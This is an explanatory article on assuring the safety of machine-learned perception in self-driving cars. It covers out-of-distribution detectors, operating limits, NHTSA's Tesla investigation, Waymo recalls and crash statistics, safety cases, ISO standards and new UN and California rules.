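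The two sides disagree less about where the approach could work. The reply recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. It describes the approach as less suitable where safety depends on what individual people do, and unsuitable for chatbots. An emergency brake falls between these groups because its physics is simple but its safety also depends on what individual pedestrians do.

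Funding has moved towards problems with exact specifications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine-learning part, because general-purpose models were improving faster than it had expected, which reduced the value of a separate effort (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes a set of mathematical tools that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people design the environment as well as the system.

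### Specifications drafted by foundation models

If AI agents can write proofs quickly, the slow part is deciding what to prove. Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, could help by drafting specifications and contracts from documents. They give two examples from driving. TARGET translates traffic rules from ordinary language into a small formal language, and then into simulated tests. SAFE does the same with crash reports, including sketches of the road, so that engineers can replay and vary real accidents.

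Both systems put a formal description between the model and the test, because a program can check that description and a person can trace it to its source. Zheng and colleagues insist on these checks and treat model drafts as hypotheses. Before engineers rely on a drafted specification, they should confirm that it is well formed, that some behaviour could satisfy it, that it follows from a stated requirement and that it fits the system's observed behaviour.

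Such checks would catch some mistakes in the rule for the emergency brake. A solver could show that a car cannot keep 2 metres from every object on a street with parked vans a metre from its lane, and the model could then propose limiting the rule to objects in the car's path. Omissions are harder to find, because a draft list of things to avoid may be well formed and consistent even if it leaves out electric scooters. A model that has read millions of documents would probably leave out less than a committee, and people could review its list far more easily than a formula over pixels.

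Zheng and colleagues also want contracts to cover more than distances. A perception system that reports a pedestrian would have to give its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it should be reliable, and report "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. The controller could then slow down before the system makes an error. But the grounding problem remains. They describe the link between symbols and sensor data as often incomplete in open environments, and do not expect better perception alone to remove the uncertainty.

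## Operating limits and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A perception system can report "unknown" at the right moment only if there is some way to detect that it is outside the conditions in which it is reliable. Engineers can write those conditions down in advance or add software that evaluates each new image while the car is driving.

An automated system's written operating limits are called its operational design domain (ODD). They list the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which the system is meant to operate. Regulators can approve or change an ODD. *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with a California regulator by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded ODD for the company on November 21, 2025.

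A run-time out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers build it from the training images or the network's responses to them, so the detector is itself learned and can be wrong.

A scene can be inside a car's operational design domain (ODD) and still trigger its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, or be outside the ODD without triggering it. Suppose the ODD is "city streets in dry daylight". A pedestrian in a carnival costume at noon is inside the ODD, but the detector may flag the image as very unfamiliar. A street at midnight is outside the ODD, yet the detector may raise no alarm if the training set included plenty of night images.

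### Limits that a car has to see

A car can enforce some limits without sensing the road. It can enforce "no freeways" with a map and a satellite position, "daylight only" with a clock, and "below 40 miles per hour" with a speedometer. Weather reports can be used to keep cars out of a district where heavy rain is likely, though they give little information about any particular street.

A car cannot follow the rule "stay out of closed lanes" using a map alone, because a map can include only closures that somebody planned and reported in time. If a crew moved a row of cones an hour ago, or police closed a lane after a crash, the car has to recognise the closure from cones, signs, flashing arrows and parked trucks. Nobody has a formula for identifying a closed lane from pixels, just as nobody has one for identifying a pedestrian.

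Such a limit therefore depends on the perception it is supposed to protect. If the car fails to recognise the cones, nothing triggers the rule. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't need a list of everything that might go wrong.

### How a detector scores an image

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer and turns these into probabilities:

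$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector raises an alarm if the network's confidence, meaning its largest probability, is too low. Raw scores of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98 percent, while 0.5 and 0 give 62 percent. This method is weak because the probabilities add up to one however odd the image is, and a network can be very confident and wrong, as with the panda it labelled "gibbon". A pedestrian detector that misses someone because the background is unusual may well output a confident "no".

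A second kind of score measures distance in feature space. Let $\phi(x)$ be the numbers in one of the network's last layers, $\mu_c$ their average over training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which records how much they normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is the square root of

$$d^2(x)=\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. With two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in each adds 25 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The score depends only on information the features retain. The Audi steering network that Cheng and colleagues studied kept little information about traffic in the next lane, so a distance computed from its features would probably miss something strange there.

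The third approach is to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training distribution and reject images where it is low. This can fail badly because the estimated density can also be high for unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

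An image can have a high density and still be of a kind that the training distribution almost never produces. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, because every tail makes a sequence less probable. In practice, nobody would ever see that sequence, and anyone who did would suspect that it came from a different coin.

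SMIRK uses a related method, an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SMIRK runs this check only after its detector reports a pedestrian, so the check can prevent ghost braking but doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

All these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, but safety depends on whether the system makes an error. A new advertisement on a bus shelter is unfamiliar but harmless. A system may fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk even if the image resembles thousands it was trained on.

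### Whether unfamiliarity can be learned

A detector of this sort has to recognise unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. Zhen Fang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied CLIP) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when that is possible. In their setting, a learner $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled familiar images. It must then deal with a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar ones, labelling the first correctly and rejecting the second. The problem is learnable for a set of rules $\mathcal{H}$ if some learner satisfies

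$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\;\le\;\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to0$$

for every mixture in the family under study. $R_D$ is the average loss on the mixture, so the learner has to approach the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$ as it gets more data.

Suppose, for example, that all the training images have a brightness between 40 and 60 on a scale of 100, and that each available rule uses a single threshold, rejecting everything darker or everything brighter than some value. "Reject below 40" is perfect if the unfamiliar images are night scenes, and "reject above 60" is perfect if they are full of glare. The training images are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to choose between the rules, and the wrong choice lets every unfamiliar image through.

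Allowing two thresholds would fix this example, but Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails in similar ways for much larger sets of rules. If the family contains every possible mixture, no learner succeeds with any set of rules that can do more than accept everything or reject everything. Even if familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, learning fails for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, under a mild further condition.

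They also find that learning is possible under some conditions, for instance with sufficiently large networks when the number of possible inputs is finite. A camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so vast that the result gives no guarantee for a training set of realistic size.

As with the theorems on domain adaptation, these are worst cases, and a developer can avoid them by specifying which unfamiliar inputs matter. For example, engineers concerned about fog and glare can collect images of both and train a detector to recognise them. This is ordinary classification, and it offers no protection against kinds of input the engineers did not include.

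### Benchmarks and false alarms

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It tested them on "far" unfamiliar images, such as close-ups of textures, and "near" ones, which show new kinds of object that resemble the ImageNet classes. It reported AUC, here the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. The confidence baseline reached about 0.85 on far images and 0.76 on near ones. One of the stronger methods, which discards the weaker internal signals before computing its score, reached about 0.96 and 0.78, so progress on obviously different images had hardly carried over to subtle cases.

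A detector with an AUC of 0.96 would work less well in a car than that figure suggests. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, it can catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images only by raising a false alarm on about 20 percent of familiar ones. At an AUC of 0.78, the false alarm rate would be about 71 percent.

Take a much better detector, which catches 95 percent of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of familiar ones, and suppose that one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames:

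1. There are 1,000 unfamiliar frames, and the detector flags 950 of them.
2. There are 999,000 familiar frames, and it flags 49,950 of them.
3. Of the 50,900 alarms, 950 are right, which is 1.9 percent.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. The table shows how much lower the false alarm rate would have to be at the same detection rate.

| False alarms on familiar frames | Share of alarms that are right |
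|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 49% |

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well. If the errors were independent, 87 percent of runs of three consecutive alarms would be correct.

A larger share of alarms is correct where unfamiliar frames are common. If fog makes half of all frames unfamiliar, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms are correct, which is a reason to combine it with weather reports. The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on how the car responds, since it can slow down slightly for each one but can't brake hard every two seconds.

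### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

A production car may carry a narrower detector that checks whether visibility is still good enough for its cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded visibility so that the driver could take over.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating that software since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 2.4 million cars. In the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle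 ahead or never detected it.

An alert is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels 60 metres before braking and another 75 metres before stopping, if the car slows by 6 metres per second every second. The alert therefore has to come at least 135 metres before the obstacle.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused crashes to be undercounted in part of the period.

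On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a later stage of an investigation and not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, requires the company to list the conditions that the system recognises and drives through, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. For each handover condition, the agency asks how long the system takes to detect the problem and then to warn the driver. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

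Complete answers would define the system's operating limits in detail. The conditions the system cannot recognise are the hardest to list, because engineers know what a learned detector misses only from the failures they have already found.

NHTSA does not attribute the crashes to distribution shift, and they may not be examples of brittleness. Glare may have obscured the vehicle ahead in the camera images, which would be a sensor failure. The agency does not report whether people could still see the vehicle in the same images. In either case, the software meant to detect poor visibility often failed to do so.

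### School buses and flooded roads

A car can also recognise a hazard perfectly well and then do the wrong thing. Two of Waymo's recalls are of this kind. (A recall of a driverless fleet normally means a change to software or operating rules, not a trip to the garage.)

American drivers must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then moved off too early. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Using these predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

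An OOD detector that examined the camera images would not have helped here. The buses were ordinary, and the failure appeared because of a change in Waymo's software, not in the roads. The failure may also have had more than one cause. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later, and that most of the violations at issue came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

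The flooded-road recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, in which an empty Waymo car encountered water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio.

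On the same day, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It enforced the new limits through weather controls and map changes, so they did not depend on a car judging the depth of the water ahead. Such limits are coarse, and in May the company paused all service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Texas Public Radio reports that by October the company said it had fixed the problem.

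### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls involve both kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 times its cars entered closed work zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

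Waymo reports that the cars in the May entries failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. It does not say how many of the seven cars each cause applied to, so some may have recognised the zone and driven in anyway.

Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. New software recognized construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and this response is mild enough to make false alarms tolerable. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported its cars' return to freeways in late July.

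The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed a second freeway recall in November, number 26E086, covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. There were eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

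A separate recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Besides seeing the officer, the car had to keep following the instruction after the officer disappeared.

The table separates recognition from action in the four recalls over buses, floods and closed lanes.

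| Recall | Did the car recognise the hazard? | What it did | First or main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes | Stopped or slowed, then moved off too early | New software |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Yes | Slowed but drove on | Limits based on weather and maps |
| Closed freeway lanes, June 2026 | No in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Entered the work zone | New software and better data on planned closures |
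| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Apparently not always | Entered the closed lane | No driverless freeway rides |

Waymo's reports on the first three recalls do not mention distribution shift, and neither do the published accounts of the fourth. The closures may well have looked different from those in the training data, which would fit the failures to recognize them. But a network can also miss cones of a kind that was common in its training data, and nobody outside the company can tell which happened without the images and the training data.

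Without waiting for a diagnosis, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. According to CBS News, the department noted that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market that had them, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

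A ban on freeways is much less precise than a ban on closed lanes and rules out many safe trips, but a car can obey it using a map. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy that would let its cars return to freeways. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

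## Road testing and safety cases in place of a specification

The evidence that the California DMV wants from Waymo has to come from tests, driving records and an argument that connects them to the risk on the road. Waymo cannot supply a proof, because nobody has defined a construction zone in terms of pixels.

### What ISO 26262 relies on

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, starts from hazards, such as braking for no reason. Engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, the goal into technical requirements, and those into requirements for each piece of software. At every step they check the new document or program against the previous one. As Salay and Czarnecki explain, this process assumes that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and does not centre on measuring how often the finished software fails.

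The process fails for a pedestrian detector because no requirement is precise enough to check the network against. Salay and Czarnecki scored the standard's verification and testing methods and found about half of them unusable without a specification. They also found that about three quarters of the verification methods, but very few of the testing methods, are unusable when people can't interpret the program.

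A deep network for detecting pedestrians usually has both problems. Together they leave at most 26 percent of verification, and possibly none, but about half of testing. Being able to read the program would help even without a specification, because anyone who found the rule "no pedestrians on snow" in it would know the rule was wrong.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from testing. Under ISO 26262, engineers fix every error they find, but Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) consider this unsuitable for perception. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, while the driver looks away from the road. If a system has to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, thorough testing will always find violations. Engineers can make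 these rarer but cannot eliminate them, so they need to know how often violations happen.

### Miles without a failure

The most direct way to find out is to drive. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability $F$ of a failure. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$, and setting this to 5 percent gives

$$F=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below $3/n$ per mile. If the rate were higher, the fleet would have less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a failure.

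In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this method to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is no worse than this takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without one.

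These are minimum distances. A single death during testing raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. For a fleet as safe as human drivers, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

### Changes in software and conditions

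The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. An update can introduce failures that earlier driving could not have revealed, as happened with the update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Under a strict application of the method, the mile count would restart at zero with every release.

It also assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same. If condition $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of all miles and causes $f_c$ failures per mile, the overall failure rate is

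$$F=\sum_c p_c\,f_c$$

Suppose a car fails once in every 10,000 miles of freezing fog. If fog makes up 0.01 percent of its miles, fog adds one failure per 100 million miles driven. If every failure were fatal, this would be close to the death rate of human drivers. In a region where fog makes up 1 percent of miles, the same car with the same failure rate in fog would have one such failure per million miles, about 90 times the human death rate.

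A clean record might give no warning of this. If fog had made up 0.001 percent of the original miles, the fleet would have had a 76 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a failure in fog.

Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* describes a study in which automated cars' performance depended heavily on conditions. In matched cases, they generally had fewer accidents than human-driven cars. However, their accident rate was 5.25 times that of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and nearly twice as high in turns.

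### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most of those miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
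| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, while average drivers would have been in about 1,020. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the figures are 7 and 93.

Waymo's figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes that were not the car's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. To make the two comparable, Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without it. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same 82 percent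 reduction.

Counting injuries doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. The record is therefore the strongest evidence so far that a car can be safe in use even though nobody has fully specified its perception. It reflects the whole car, including its different sensors and its driving within speed limits, so it does not give an error rate for any one network.

Independent researchers have reached similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

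Waymo had 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not provide theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

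### What the crash record leaves open

Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) treats the question as open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Waymo's rate of serious injuries is about a tenth of the human rate. The reply is convincing for injuries in the places where Waymo operates, because the company's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries where average drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance.

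The doubts are still justified for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would be only borderline evidence of an improvement. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Instead, it simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

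In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected that nobody yet knew whether Waymo was saving lives. He estimated that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week. Its mileage has since grown so much that the estimate is out of date, but his objection about deaths still holds.

The record is also limited to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The cities have little snow, and the analysis excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes. None of those autumn incidents injured anyone, so an injury count would have left them out even if it had included freeways. Waymo also combines data from many software releases, which increases statistical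 power but could hide a recent decline in safety.

### Testing the parts

A crash record cannot justify the first release of a new system, because the system has to be on the road to produce one. Test driving before release could supply the evidence, but it would take a large fleet many years, a problem that Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap". Their solution is to measure the parts separately and calculate the failure rate of the whole. In their example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian:

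1. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.
2. To allow for the limited sample, the engineers estimate the probabilities of a miss as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.
3. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about $(1\times2+1\times3+2\times3)/1002^2$, or 1 in 91,000.

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

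This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 1,000 takes place in rain so heavy that two sensors fail together, the car misses at least one pedestrian in 1,000, about 90 times the estimate. The engineers could easily overlook this, because 1,000 encounters have a 37 percent chance of including no such rain. The BMW framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures.

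BMW's framework compares the system's calculated risk with that of human drivers. At each of three levels of severity, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by a set safety factor. After release, the company monitors the cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road if the cars do not behave as the model predicted.

### SMIRK's safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK's pedestrian detector. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 documents in six stages, starting with the scope of the argument and ending with tests of the finished system.

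SMIRK's developers restricted it to easy operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They derived limits on the detector's errors from SMIRK's top requirement, then used those limits to set requirements for the data, such as images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Engineers who had not helped to develop the detector then tested it on 208,884 new images.

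| | Limit | Detector alone | With check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

On its own, the detector produced too many false detections. The check for unfamiliar images solved this, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose about eighteenfold. Across all distances, the check added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were images of one figure, a construction worker. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes.

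Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object from then on, so one such error could prevent the car from braking for a road worker. The car did brake in all four main system tests that included the worker. The misses also stayed within the 7 percent limit, so this result counts as a success in the safety case.

Publishing the safety case lets outsiders check it. For example, its requirements allow two or more misses in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3 percent. With the check for unfamiliar images, the measured figure was 2.3 percent, which meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit.

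The system tests included 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Neither collision violates the top requirement, which is to brake when a collision is imminent, whether or not braking prevents it.

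The tests for ghost braking were less demanding, because the only objects SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and cubes. A street also contains dogs, statues and mannequins. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offers too little variety in these objects, and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Choosing the limits is a more general difficulty. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent from an example in the guidance for AMLAS and checked that it worked for SMIRK in simulation. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

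### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It covers a danger such as potholes only if the system's definition already requires the car to respond to them. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a fault. Engineers following it look for conditions that could cause such dangers, test the dangerous scenarios they know of, search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. They continue the work after release by monitoring the cars in use.

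ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and shifts the focus from the program to the data and training tools.

Werling and colleagues argue that these standards are not enough for cars that drive without constant supervision. ISO 21448 suggests converting an acceptable risk for the vehicle into error limits for each component but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already done so. SMIRK's 93 percent, for example, was borrowed rather than derived from an acceptable risk for the vehicle.

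A system needs less road testing when a driver supervises it. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a lane-keeping system is allowed to drift out of its lane once in 1,000 hours because the driver can easily correct it. About 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to demonstrate that rate.

### What regulators require

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document a safety case, and monitor their cars in use. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout a car's life and show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). The drafts relied on these measures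 more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Rules California adopted in April 2026 require both test mileage and a safety case. According to Automotive Fleet, a company must drive a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial use. Even 100,000 miles without a failure would show only that the car fails less than once in about 33,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported injury about once in 1.3 million miles, so most of the evidence about injuries has to come from the safety case.

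Old evidence may not apply to new conditions, so California's rules also impose further mileage and safety-case requirements after certain changes. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven such kinds of change, each requiring a new permit decision, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation.

One objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument and selects the evidence. Audits and monitoring reduce this problem but do not remove it, because auditors have no specification of correct perception either. A fixed test would be more objective, but developers could tune their systems to it, and it would cover only the situations its designers had thought of. Crash records provide a check that the manufacturer cannot write itself, but only after release. The FIA, an international motoring federation,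 calls the UN rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft regulation required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Waymo's crash statistics use a lower standard, because they compare its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does compare its software with an attentive driver in separate research on avoiding collisions, which helps it decide whether a release is ready for the road.
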